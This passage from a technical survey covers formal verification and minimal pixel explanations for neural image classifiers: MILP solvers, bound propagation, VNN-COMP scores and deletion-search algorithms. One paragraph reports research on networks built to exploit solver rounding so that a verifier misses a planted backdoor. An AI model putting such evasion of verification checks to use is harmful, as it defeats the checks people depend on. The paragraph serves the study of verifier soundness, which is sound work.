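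| Dataset | Network | Original method (s) | With simplification (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3 layers of 8 neurons | 187 | 189 |
| Digits | 6 layers of 12 neurons | 3,505 | 376 |
| MNIST | 4 layers of 8 neurons | 1,456 | 2,444 |
| MNIST | 4 layers of 10 neurons | 5,268 | 2,900 |
| MNIST | 6 layers of 8 neurons | 9,171 | 2,513 |

The biggest reduction, 89%, was on the larger Digits network. But the new method was slower on eight of the 14 networks tested, mostly the smaller ones, where the extra work on intervals and constraints took more time than it saved. The deepest MNIST network still took about two minutes per image, and no network had more than 100 hidden neurons.

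Gomes and colleagues also report that the time spent in CPLEX on that MNIST network fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13. The second figure is doubtful, because interval arithmetic can only free pixels, so every pixel in the final explanation still needs at least one solver call. On the other four datasets, the reported solver time is about 3 milliseconds per sample whatever the network's size, which may mean that the program recorded only one call per sample. The total times are safer to compare.

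### Fast bounds in place of linear programs

For every case it examines, a general MILP solver solves a linear program that has variables for all the neurons. This becomes slow for networks with thousands of ReLUs. Two newer verifiers, α,β-CROWN and OVAL, still use branch and bound but compute the lower bounds differently.

They replace each unstable ReLU with two straight lines, one above its graph and one below. The upper line is the top of the triangle. The lower line is α·z, where α can be any number between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines from the last layer back to the first leaves a weighted sum of pixels that the score can never fall below. The minimum of this sum is easy to calculate, since each pixel can take its worst value independently. For the three-pixel network, the substitution gives

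s ≥ 1.5 − (z1 + 1)/2 − (z2 + 1)/2 = 0.5,

the same bound as the linear program. Plain interval arithmetic would let both ReLUs output 1 at once and give only −0.5.

Every choice of α gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve the values step by step and stop at any time. It accounts for splits with a second set of numbers, β. In the case where z1 ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts β·z1 from the score s, with β ≥ 0. This never raises the score, so a lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on s.

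With the same limits L and U, α and β can at best match the linear program's bound. But they are faster to compute with, because the calculation consists mainly of matrix multiplications, which suit graphics processors (GPUs). De Palma and colleagues, who use OVAL for their explanations, process up to 2,000 cases at once. α,β-CROWN can also tighten the relaxation with cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that exclude some impossible combinations of neuron values.

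General solvers are still useful for small problems. De Palma and colleagues found it faster to call the MILP solver Gurobi before any splitting on networks with 20 ReLUs. With 100 ReLUs, calling Gurobi first was better on MNIST, but not on GTSRB or CIFAR-10. On harder networks, they call Gurobi only when a case has no unstable ReLUs left, which makes the remaining problem a linear program.

Their largest network had seven layers and 230,000 ReLUs. With a limit of 60 seconds per check, an ordinary deletion search on three MNIST images found no counterexamples. It kept an average of 452 pixels per image, each because its check timed out.

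### Competition results

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The best tool on each benchmark then receives 100 points, and the others receive points in proportion to their scores. The regular track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so the highest possible totals were 1,600 and 2,400.

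The scores below come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), which ranks seven tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), which ranks 13.

| Tool | Main method | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | GPU bounds with branch and bound, MILP for some small networks | 1st (1,567) | 1st (2,344) |
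| vibecheck | bounds, MILP and GPU branch and bound | – | 2nd (2,279) |
| PyRAT | propagated sets with branch and bound | 3rd (1,228) | 3rd (1,814) |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with propagated bounds | 2nd (1,430) | 4th (1,726) |
| nnenum | propagated sets with linear programs, on CPUs | 6th (740) | 11th (489) |

Neither year's entries included a general SMT solver, Marabou or a tool that relies on MILP alone, so the results do not directly compare the three families. They do show that successful tools combine them. NeuralSAT, for example, has the DPLL(T) structure of an SMT solver and learns from conflicts, but it uses bounds on the neurons to rule out cases. According to both reports, the best tools use GPU bound propagation with branch and bound.

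The runner-up in 2026, vibecheck, was new that year, built in two months by a team at Stony Brook University using the coding agent Claude Code. It gave no wrong answers in the regular track. NeuralSAT had 94 answers counted as wrong, including any that lacked a required counterexample, and the penalties probably contributed to its fall to fourth place.

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track in 2026. Most of these are not checks with hundreds of free pixels. Some networks have only two to six inputs, and many image problems use a very small radius. A new benchmark gives a better idea of the difficulty on images. Its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness checks for six convolutional networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. About 5% timed out overall, and 14% did on the worst network, although all six had been trained to make verification easier. A deletion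 search on a CIFAR-10 image makes about a thousand checks if each pixel counts as one feature, so even a low rate of timeouts can leave unnecessary pixels in the explanation.

### Solver tolerances and rounding

The big-M constraints describe a ReLU exactly, but solvers satisfy them only approximately. By default, CPLEX and Gurobi accept a solution that violates a constraint by up to 0.000001, and they accept a switch value within 0.00001 of a whole number. If U is 1,000, a switch at 0.00001 counts as off but still lets the ReLU output 0.01. Loose limits can therefore make the answer less accurate as well as slower to find.

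An error of this kind produces false counterexamples, which are easy to detect by running the image through the network. Errors in the other direction are more serious. If the solver computes a limit slightly too small, or a lower bound slightly too high, it can miss a real counterexample, and a deletion search would then free a pixel that it should have kept. The search never fixes a freed pixel again, so later checks cannot correct the mistake and the final set is not sufficient.

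Researchers have built networks that exploit such errors. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues used very large and very small weights to make a MILP-based verifier miss a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the predicted class. Slightly changing the weights at random stopped this attack, but the team expected others to be possible. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity also attacked deployed networks, and their attack misled every verifier they tested.

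Such networks are built deliberately as attacks, but rounding has also affected ordinary comparisons between verifiers. In 2025, the organisers of VNN-COMP found counterexamples that changed the predicted class on one type of hardware but not on another, so they scored the competition twice, once requiring an exact violation and once allowing an error of one millionth. With the error allowed, more counterexamples were accepted, so more claimed proofs counted as wrong. NeuralSAT's wrong answers rose from 5 to 17 and CORA's from 2 to 20, and NNV and nnenum swapped places in the ranking.

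Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance is unsatisfactory because it changes the problem, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. Under the 2026 rules, the altered input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the required result by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot be used against another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but does not settle which answer is right, because the reference run also rounds.

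A separate program can check a MILP proof much as it would check a Marabou proof certificate. For every closed case, it uses the solver's multipliers to recalculate the lower bound with exact fractions. It must also confirm the limits L and U. The competition does not yet require such proofs, though the organisers name them as a long-term goal.

Exact recalculation does not account for rounding in the deployed network. *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* accounts for this rounding using MILP. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) does so for certificates based on Lipschitz constants, which bound how fast a network's output can change. Without such a method or a safety margin on the score, an "exact" explanation from a MILP solver is exact only up to the solver's tolerances and the deployed network's rounding.

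## From one check to a whole explanation: how pixel count multiplies the cost

A verifier checks whether one set of pixels is sufficient, but finding an explanation takes hundreds of these checks. According to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), computing an explanation within a radius is as hard as deciding adversarial robustness, apart from the effect of the number of features. Images have from several hundred to tens of thousands of features.

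### The deletion search

A deletion search finds a subset-minimal explanation in four steps:

1. Fix every pixel at its original value.
2. Take the next pixel in the traversal order. Ask the verifier whether the class stays the same when this pixel can vary together with all the pixels freed so far.
3. If the verifier answers "proved", free the pixel. Otherwise keep it fixed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pixel has had one turn.

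Suppose the verifier is sound and complete. The search starts with every pixel fixed, which is a sufficient set, and frees a pixel only after the verifier proves that the remaining fixed pixels are sufficient. The final set S is therefore sufficient.

S is subset-minimal, meaning that no proper subset of it is sufficient. For each pixel p in S, the verifier found a counterexample when the search tried to free p, and that counterexample changes only p and pixels freed earlier. The search never fixes a freed pixel again, so the pixels freed earlier are still free at the end. The same counterexample therefore shows that S without p is not sufficient. Every proper subset of S leaves at least one such p free, and freeing more pixels never restores sufficiency.

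The search also produces one counterexample for each pixel it keeps. VeriX returns these images with the explanation, as examples of how the class could change.

### How the order changes the result

Consider a network with three pixels between 0 and 1 and the score

s = x1 + ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1) − 0.5,

with class A if s is above 0. The image (1, 1, 1) has a score of 1.5. The table follows two deletion searches over the full range.

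| Order | Pixel tried | Free in this check | Lowest score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2, x3, x1 | x2 | x2 | 0.5 | free |
| | x3 | x2, x3 | 0.5 | free |
| | x1 | x1, x2, x3 | −0.5 | keep |
| x1, x2, x3 | x1 | x1 | 0.5 | free |
| | x2 | x1, x2 | −0.5 | keep |
| | x3 | x1, x3 | −0.5 | keep |

The search that starts with x2 returns {x1}, and the one that starts with x1 returns {x2, x3}. Both sets are subset-minimal, but the second is twice as large.

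Scoring each pixel separately does not help to choose between these orders, because setting any one pixel to 0 lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.5 and the gradient is 1 for all three. The difference appears only when two pixels vary together. Freeing both x2 and x3 can lower the score no more than freeing one of them. *FAME* (2026) raises a related objection, that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which the explanation is supposed to reveal.

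### The time for one image

In the VeriX tests, Wu and colleagues limited each check to 300 seconds. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so at one check per pixel, a search could take up to 235,200 seconds, or about 65 hours. Most checks finished far sooner. The average was 175 seconds per image, or about 0.2 seconds per check.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for photo classifiers, has 50,176 pixels. With the same time limit per check, one explanation could take 174 days. Even at 0.2 seconds per check it would take about three hours, but checks on a network for such images would be much slower than that.

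Checks slow down as more pixels become free, so *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) proposes skipping some of the checks. If changing one pixel alone can change the class, every sufficient explanation contains that pixel, so the search can keep it without another check. If changing two pixels together can change the class, every sufficient explanation contains at least one of them.

### Better traversal orders

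VeriX ranks pixels by sensitivity. It replaces one pixel at a time, runs the network and records how far the confidence in the predicted class falls. The search then tries the least sensitive pixels first. VeriX sets the pixel to 0 for traffic signs but inverts it for MNIST, because most of the MNIST background is already 0.

This order reduced the average MNIST explanation to 181 pixels, from 294 with a random order. On GTSRB, the average fell only from 384 to 357. The searches took slightly longer than with a random order.

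*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, VeriX+, that ranks pixels by their effect within the radius ε. The effect of inverting a pixel from black to white may poorly predict the effect of a 5% change. VeriX+ therefore lets one pixel at a time vary by up to ε and uses bound propagation to compute a guaranteed lower limit on the predicted class's logit. It tries the pixels with the highest limits first. On a convolutional network for GTSRB, this reduced the average explanation from 569 pixels to 356.

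On MNIST, the new order made explanations only about five to seven pixels smaller. An earlier version of the paper, *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), suggests that the older explanations were already close to the smallest possible. Nobody has computed the smallest ones for these networks, so this remains a guess.

The prediction can change even if the predicted class's logit hardly falls, because another class's logit may rise. De Palma and colleagues therefore rank pixels by a lower bound on the predicted class's lead over the others. On CIFAR-10, using networks with 100 ReLUs, their order gave explanations of 204 pixels, against 223 for the VeriX+ order. On MNIST, with networks of the same size, the VeriX+ order gave smaller explanations, with 77 pixels against 102. Computing the lead with plain interval arithmetic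 reduced the 102 to 83, although its bounds are looser. Tighter bounds on single pixels therefore do not necessarily give a better order for freeing many pixels together.

### Freeing pixels in batches

If a hundred consecutive pixels in the order are all unnecessary, one check can free them together. VeriX+ uses this in a form of binary search. It tries to free the first half of the remaining pixels as a batch. If the verifier proves this is safe, the whole batch becomes free. If not, VeriX+ splits the batch and tries the parts, down to single pixels if necessary. It then does the same with the other half.

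With a complete verifier, trying pixels in batches gives the same result as trying them one by one in the same order, and only the number of checks changes. In the three-pixel network, the order x2, x3, x1 takes two checks instead of three, because x2 and x3 pass as one batch. The order x1, x2, x3 takes four, because the batch of x1 and x2 fails and the search must then try x1 and x2 separately.

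VeriX+ can instead use QuickXplain, an algorithm that Junker published in 2004 for finding small sets of conflicting constraints. When QuickXplain cannot free one half of a group of pixels, it tries the other half before dividing either, which can change the order in which pixels become free. Starting from x1, x2, x3, it fails to free x1 and x2 together, then frees x3. It then fails to free x1, frees x2 and keeps x1. After five checks it returns {x1}, whereas a one-by-one search in that order returns {x2, x3}.

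For an MNIST image, the number of checks depends on how many pixels the search can free.

| Search | If all 784 pixels can be freed | If all 784 must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One by one | 784 | 784 |
| Binary search | 2 | 1,295 |
| QuickXplain | 10 | 1,566 |

Wu, Li and colleagues call the last column the worst case, but QuickXplain can exceed it slightly. Their formula gives four checks for three pixels, and the example above took five. Both methods save the most checks when the explanation is small and the unnecessary pixels are next to each other in the order.

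VeriX+ also speeds up the individual checks. It first tests the class with the second-highest logit, since a counterexample is usually easiest to find there, and one counterexample ends the check. On the GTSRB network, this change alone reduced the time per image from 1,898 to 1,313 seconds.

The next table gives average sizes and times on convolutional networks, with Marabou as the verifier. The radius is 5% for MNIST and 1% for the other two datasets. The averages leave out images whose explanation is empty.

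| Dataset | VeriX | VeriX+, binary search | VeriX+, QuickXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 106 pixels, 439 s | 101 pixels, 42 s | 101 pixels, 47 s |
| GTSRB | 569 pixels, 1,898 s | 356 pixels, 251 s | 355 pixels, 330 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 665 pixels, 1,617 s | 554 pixels, 371 s | 553 pixels, 482 s |

With the new order, QuickXplain removed less than one more pixel on average and took longer. With VeriX's old order, it had reduced the GTSRB explanations from 569 to 506 pixels, so it seems useful mainly when the order is poor.

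Training also affects how much batching saves. Wu, Li and colleagues retrained an MNIST network on adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. Explanations of correct predictions shrank from 177 to 128 pixels on average, and the share of correctly classified images that needed no fixed pixels rose from 4% to 52%.

*FAME* calls VeriX+ the state of the art for explaining neural networks in this way. Its developers, Wu, Li and colleagues, write that it does not yet scale to large modern models.

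### Searching for one necessary pixel at a time

Izza and colleagues use binary search differently, to find the first pixel in the order that they cannot free. They test freeing more or fewer pixels from the start of the order until they find the exact pixel at which a counterexample appears. For 784 pixels, this takes about ten checks. That pixel stays fixed, all earlier ones become free, and the search starts again for the next necessary pixel.

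The number of checks therefore grows with the size of the explanation. An explanation of 176 pixels can need up to about 1,760 checks, more than twice as many as a one-by-one search. In tests by Wu, Li and colleagues on a fully connected MNIST network, the method of Izza and colleagues averaged 1,203 checks and 82 seconds, while VeriX+ with QuickXplain averaged 437 checks and 36 seconds. The explanations were similar in size, at 176 and 168 pixels, so most of the difference comes from the search. On GTSRB and CIFAR-10, the VeriX+ explanations were also much smaller, so those comparisons mix the effects of the search and the pixel order.

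Izza and colleagues also run checks in parallel. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) describes a related algorithm, SwiftCXp, that divides the ordered features into chunks. Several processors check different chunks at once, and the search continues inside a chunk that contains a transition. With 27 processors, the search can locate one pixel among 784 in two rounds of checks, instead of ten rounds with one processor. The total work rises from ten checks to 54, and each round lasts as long as its slowest check, which parallel search doesn't speed up.

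### ViTaX: about ten checks for a different guarantee

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, which needs only about log2(n) checks for n features because it proves a different statement. An MNIST image takes about ten checks, and an image with 50,176 pixels takes about 16.

The user names a target class, such as "60 km/h" for an image of a stop sign. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly the target class's logit responds to them, strongest first. It then looks for the largest k such that the top k pixels can vary by ε without the target class's logit reaching the original class's. If this fails for one k, it fails for every larger k, so a single binary search finds the limit.

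ViTaX reports the pixels that may vary. Fixing all the others guarantees only that the target class does not win, so the stop sign in this example could still be classified as "no passing". The fixed pixels may also include unnecessary ones, because ViTaX stops testing at the first failure in the ranking. In the three-pixel network with the ranking x2, x1, x3, it would report {x2} and leave x1 and x3 fixed, although x3 could also vary.

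ViTaX took 12 seconds per image on MNIST and 47 on GTSRB, compared with 700 and 1,536 for VeriX. The explanation sizes reported for MNIST measure different things, although Wang and colleagues compare them and count the smaller as better. VeriX's size is the 472 pixels it holds fixed, while ViTaX's is the 121 pixels it allows to vary. ViTaX's guarantee therefore holds the other 663 pixels fixed, and it becomes weaker as the reported set shrinks.

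A test of different solvers shows the problem with this measure. An exact solver took 31 seconds and found that 130 pixels could vary on average, while an approximate but sound solver took 2 seconds and found 111. The second set is smaller because the proof was less precise, not because the explanation is better.

For larger networks, including one with about 694,000 parameters, ViTaX uses the CP-Star solver and finishes in under 70 seconds per MNIST image. But in the solver comparison, CP-Star accepted slightly more pixels on average than the exact solver. A sound solver cannot prove more than an exact one that finishes its checks. If both ran on the same images, CP-Star must have accepted some unsafe sets, so its results on larger networks may not be proofs.

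### FaVeX: reusing work between checks

Consecutive checks in a deletion search usually differ by only one free pixel. FaVeX, the system by De Palma and colleagues, uses this similarity in two ways.

One way to save work is to reuse the branches of earlier searches. If branch and bound has split a check into three cases according to whether certain ReLUs are on or off, the next check starts from those cases and recomputes their bounds. This is sound because the cases still cover every image, whichever pixels are free. Storing too many cases can slow the next check, so FaVeX limits their number and starts again from the undivided problem when the limit is exceeded.

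FaVeX also reuses failed attacks. Before starting a long proof, a verifier usually searches for a counterexample by changing the free pixels in the direction that most reduces the predicted class's lead. If this fails, FaVeX starts from the image that came closest to another class in the previous check, keeps the previously free pixels at their values in that image, and varies only the new pixel. In the three-pixel network, freeing x1 leads to the image (0, 1, 1), with a score of 0.5. When x2 is also freed, FaVeX keeps x1 at 0 and varies x2. Setting x2 to 0 gives a score of −0.5, which is a counterexample. The restricted attack may miss other counterexamples, but if it fails, the verifier still runs its full search.

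FaVeX starts with binary search, giving each check on a batch of pixels only a tenth of the normal time limit. The first time it fails to free a single pixel, it switches to checking the remaining pixels one by one. De Palma and colleagues found that long stretches of unnecessary pixels become rare after that point, so checking more batches would mostly waste time.

The FaVeX experiments used fully connected networks with two hidden layers and the same verifier for every search method. The table gives averages over 100 images.

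| ReLUs | Dataset and ε | Pixels fixed | One by one (s) | Binary search (s) | FaVeX (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | MNIST, 0.1 | 71 | 183 | 65 | 21 |
| 20 | GTSRB, 0.05 | 352 | 518 | 345 | 26 |
| 100 | MNIST, 0.2 | 83 | 243 | 146 | 48 |
| 100 | GTSRB, 0.1 | 287 | 688 | 477 | 30 |
| 100 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 204 | 468 | 198 | 14 |

FaVeX was up to 13 times faster than binary search on the networks with 20 ReLUs and up to 16 times faster on those with 100. On MNIST it was about three times faster. The restricted attack contributed most to the speedup. On GTSRB with 100 ReLUs, reusing branches reduced the time from 477 to 275 seconds, adding the attack reduced it to 55, and switching to single pixels reduced it to 30.

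### What a timeout leaves unproved

A pixel whose check times out stays fixed, so the final set is still sufficient. But proving that the set is subset-minimal requires a counterexample for every fixed pixel, and a timeout provides none. To measure how much undecided checks can enlarge an explanation, Wu and colleagues replaced the complete verifier in VeriX with DeepPoly, which propagates bounds without splitting into cases. The average explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels on MNIST, and from 357 to 385 on GTSRB with a radius of only 0.5%.

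Undecided answers can also make binary search return a different set from a one-by-one search. A large batch may time out although each of its parts would pass, or it may pass although one of its parts would time out. In the FaVeX tests the effect was tiny, with the different methods' average explanation sizes between 286.99 and 287.02 pixels on GTSRB with 100 ReLUs.

On large networks, timeouts can make the result almost uninformative. For the network with 230,000 ReLUs in the previous section, De Palma and colleagues needed about four hours (14,300 seconds) per MNIST image. The verifier found no counterexample, so it did not show that any of the 452 pixels in the average explanation is necessary. If all 452 checks had run to the 60-second limit, they would have taken seven and a half hours, so many must have ended undecided before reaching it.

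### Verifier-optimal explanations

De Palma and colleagues respond to these timeouts with a new kind of explanation, which they call verifier-optimal. It divides the pixels into three groups:

- invariants, which the verifier has proved can vary together
- counterfactuals, for which it has found a counterexample
- unknowns, for which the check ended undecided.

The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns. Fixing both groups is sufficient, because only the invariants are then free.

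The main change is that the new search lets an undecided pixel vary in all later checks, whereas an ordinary deletion search holds it fixed. The new search still lists the pixel as part of the explanation. With more pixels free to vary, counterexamples are easier to find, and each one ends a check that might otherwise run until the time limit.

The table compares the two kinds of explanation on convolutional networks with about 25,000 and 230,000 ReLUs. The radius is 0.25 for MNIST. For CIFAR-10, it is 8/255 on the smaller network and 16/255 on the larger. The averages cover ten images for the smaller network but only three for the larger.

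| ReLUs | Dataset | Kind | Counterfactuals | Unknowns | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | MNIST | ordinary | 0 | 248 | 2,690 |
| 25,000 | MNIST | verifier-optimal | 160 | 94 | 613 |
| 25,000 | CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0 | 461 | 8,984 |
| 25,000 | CIFAR-10 | verifier-optimal | 210 | 252 | 1,151 |
| 230,000 | MNIST | ordinary | 0 | 452 | 14,318 |
| 230,000 | MNIST | verifier-optimal | 207 | 249 | 4,447 |
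| 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0 | 731 | 25,487 |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | verifier-optimal | 467 | 266 | 6,533 |

The new explanations are up to 3% larger in total but took between an eighth and a third of the time to compute. They also separate pixels with a concrete counterexample from pixels for which the verifier yielded no information. In one MNIST example, the counterfactuals cover a small part of the image and suggest how the digit could turn into another.

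FaVeX's large speed-ups do not carry over to these networks. For verifier-optimal explanations on the largest network, FaVeX took 4,447 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 7,980 for a one-by-one search. On CIFAR-10, it took 6,533 seconds compared with 6,869, only 5% less. Plain binary search was slower than trying pixels one by one, because when explanations are large it has to divide most batches down to single pixels. Reusing branches did not help either. De Palma and colleagues think that with so many ReLUs, a split that helps one check is unlikely to help the next.

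This search can find a counterexample for a pixel that is not necessary in the ordinary sense, because the unknowns may have changed too. Suppose the verifier times out when it tries to free x1 in the three-pixel network. The new search lists x1 as an unknown and lets it vary from then on. When it tries x2, it finds a counterexample with x1 and x2 both at 0, and the same happens with x3. The resulting explanation contains all three pixels, with x2 and x3 as counterfactuals. Yet {x1} alone is sufficient, and an ordinary deletion search with the same timeout would have returned it.

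De Palma and colleagues show the same effect in a worked example with nine features, where the seventh is undecided. The verifier proves that the eighth can vary if the seventh is fixed, but finds a counterexample if the seventh is free, so the eighth becomes a counterfactual. This conflicts with their formal definition, under which the verifier cannot add any single counterfactual or unknown to the invariants. They prove that verifier-optimal explanations are subset-minimal only when the verifier is complete and so leaves no unknowns.

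The counterexamples still show that if only the counterfactuals are fixed, freeing any one of them allows the class to change. The counterfactuals would therefore form a subset-minimal explanation if someone could also prove that they are sufficient by themselves. That proof would have to let all the unknowns vary together with the invariants, and the verifier could not complete that check.

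## Replacing the solver with propagated bounds

To prove that a set of pixels is sufficient, it is enough to find a positive lower bound on the original class's lead over each other class as the free pixels vary. Bound propagation computes lower bounds on these leads in polynomial time, without splitting any ReLU into cases. The bounds may be far below the true minimum leads. If any bound is 0 or less, the check stays undecided, because bounds alone never produce a counterexample.

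### Interval propagation

The cheapest method is interval propagation, which carries the interval arithmetic from the MILP section all the way to the score:

1. A fixed pixel's limits both equal its value. A free pixel's limits are the ends of its allowed range.
2. The lower limit of a weighted sum uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. The upper limit does the reverse.
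3. A ReLU replaces negative limits with 0.

This takes about as long as running the network twice. For the three-pixel network from the first section, with x1 fixed at 1 and the other pixels free over the full range, it gives these intervals:

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| x2 and x3 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 − x3 and x3 − x2 | −1 | 1 |
| h1 and h2 | 0 | 1 |
| s = 2 − h1 − h2 − 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

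The true lowest score is 0.5, but the interval reaches down to −0.5, so it can't prove that the score stays positive. The bound allows for h1 and h2 both being 1 on the same image, which is impossible.

A deletion search that relies on these intervals therefore keeps a pixel it could have freed.

| Pixel tried | Free in this check | Interval bound | True lowest score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
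| x3 | x3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | free |
| x2 | x2, x3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | keep |
| x1 | x1, x3 | −1.5 | −1.5 | keep |

The search returns {x1, x2}, although {x1} is sufficient.

### Linear bounds

Linear bounds keep track of how neurons depend on the same pixels. The best-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. It computes a weighted sum of the pixels that the score never falls below:

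1. Find limits L and U for the input z of every ReLU.
2. Enclose each unstable ReLU between the two lines from the MILP section, the top of the triangle and α·z.
3. Start from the formula for the score and replace each ReLU output with one of its lines. Use the lower line if the output has a positive coefficient and the upper line if it has a negative one.
4. Write each ReLU input as a weighted sum of the previous layer, and repeat step 3 until only pixels remain.
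5. Give each free pixel its worst value.

For the three-pixel network, the MILP section used this substitution to get a bound of 0.5 with x1 fixed at 1. If x1 is left as a variable, the terms in x2 and x3 cancel, which gives

s ≥ 2·x1 − 1.5.

A deletion search in the same order as before now frees both x3 and x2 and returns {x1}.

Step 1 takes most of the time, because finding good limits for each neuron requires a separate run of steps 3 to 5. For m layers of n neurons, the total time is proportional to m²n³. Doubling the width of the network therefore makes the method about eight times slower, whereas a solver's worst-case time doubles with every additional unstable ReLU. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang and colleagues needed 3.6 seconds per image on one processor thread to find the largest radius that CROWN could prove. That time covers several runs of the method.

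These methods are collectively called linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, or LiRPA. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) extended them from simple chains of layers to general network structures, much as standard software computes gradients for any network. They also describe a hybrid that needs less computation because it uses interval propagation for step 1 and linear bounds only for the output.

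### Minimal relative to the bounds

Both searches return a sufficient set, but {x1, x2} is not subset-minimal. It is minimal only in the sense that interval propagation cannot prove that any further pixel may vary. *FAME* calls the corresponding set for linear bounds an abstract minimal explanation. Two people can therefore get different "minimal" explanations from the same network, image, radius and traversal order if they compute bounds differently.

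Linear bounds are not always the tighter ones. Take four pixels between 0 and 1, an image with all four at 1, and the score

s = x1 + ReLU(x2 + x3 + x4 − 2) − 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 if U is at least −L, and to 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. If x2 and x3 are free, the ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1, so α is 1 and the bound on the score is −0.5. Interval propagation, which uses only the fact that a ReLU is never negative, gives a bound of 0.5.

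If x4 is free as well, L falls to −2, α becomes 0 and the linear bound rises to 0.5. CROWN can therefore prove that x2, x3 and x4 may vary together, but not that x2 and x3 may vary while x4 is fixed. A one-by-one search in the order x2, x3, x4, x1 frees only x2, although fixing x1 alone is sufficient. Optimising α, as α,β-CROWN does, solves the problem in this example.

One pass through the pixels is enough with a complete verifier, but CROWN may need more because a pixel that fails its check can pass after other pixels are freed. The last stage of FAME therefore restarts its scan after every pixel it frees. In the worst case, this takes n(n + 1)/2 bound computations for n pixels, or about 308,000 for an MNIST image, though many of them can run in parallel.

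### One loss per pixel

A deletion search uses only the verifier's verdict on each check. But verifiers in the CROWN family also compute bounds on every neuron, and Refaeli and colleagues note that other programs can extract these bounds. FAME uses the coefficients of a linear bound to free many pixels at once.

For each other class i, CROWN gives a linear function of the pixels that the original class's lead over i never falls below. Let g_i be the value of this function at the original image, and let c_ij be the most that changing pixel j can lower it. The pixels in a set A can all vary together if, for every class i,

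the sum of c_ij over all pixels j in A is less than g_i.

The linear function has the form of a perceptron, so the losses from different pixels add up. Losses in the network do not add up this way, so checking pixels one at a time cannot justify freeing several together. For example, in the previous section's network, with s = x1 + ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1) − 0.5, any one pixel can vary without changing the class, but varying x1 and x2 together can change it.

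For the three-pixel network from the first section, the linear function over the full range is 2·x1 − 1.5, which equals 0.5 at the original image. Changing x1 can lower it by 2, and x2 and x3 don't affect it. One bound computation is therefore enough to free x2 and x3 together, without a traversal order.

Choosing the largest possible set A is a knapsack problem. Each of the other classes sets a capacity g_i, and freeing a pixel uses some of each capacity. With two classes there is only one capacity, so freeing the pixels with the smallest losses first is optimal. The problem is NP-hard with more classes, but a MILP solver can handle moderate sizes, using one binary variable per pixel and one constraint for each of the other classes.

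The faster alternative is a greedy search. For each pixel, it computes the share of each knapsack that the pixel would fill, and it takes the pixel whose largest share is smallest. This can miss the best answer. For example, suppose there are two knapsacks of capacity 10 and three pixels with losses (5, 5), (9, 0) and (0, 9). The search takes the first pixel, which leaves too little room for either of the others, although those two would have fitted together.

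*FAME* also describes a case in which the bounds allow two pixels to vary together but neither to vary alone. This can happen when CROWN recomputes the bounds for each set, as in the four-pixel example, but not with a single linear function, because no loss is negative.

### Limiting how many pixels may change

The linear function must hold for every image in the domain on which CROWN computed it. If that domain lets all pixels vary, the limits on the ReLUs are wide and the function can be far too low, even at the original image. In the three-pixel network, the function gives 0.5 at the original image, where the true score is 1.5. If some g_i is 0 or less, this method cannot free any pixel, even one that the network ignores.

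FAME therefore computes the bounds on a smaller domain, in which any pixels may differ from the original image, but at most m at once. With a radius of 0.05, the example neuron in the SMT section stays on unless more than 400 pixels can vary. It is therefore stable if at most 100 pixels can vary, but unstable if all 784 pixels of an MNIST image can. Xu and colleagues had already computed bounds of this type for text classifiers, allowing synonyms to replace a limited number of words.

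The bounds cover only images with at most m changed pixels, so a batch can contain at most m pixels. The published pseudocode checks this limit before adding a pixel rather than after, so if taken literally it would allow m + 1 pixels and the proof would no longer hold.

After freeing a first batch of pixels, FAME computes new bounds on a domain in which those pixels and at most m others may vary. If 300 pixels are already free and the aim is to free 50 more, the bounds must cover changes to those 300 and any 50 others. Without this step, they would have to cover changes to any 350 pixels. In every round, FAME tries each possible m and keeps the largest batch. When no batch can enlarge the free set, it tests the remaining pixels one at a time with CROWN. This last stage uses a traversal order, although *FAME* presents the method as eliminating the need for one.

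### Measuring the distance to a subset-minimal explanation

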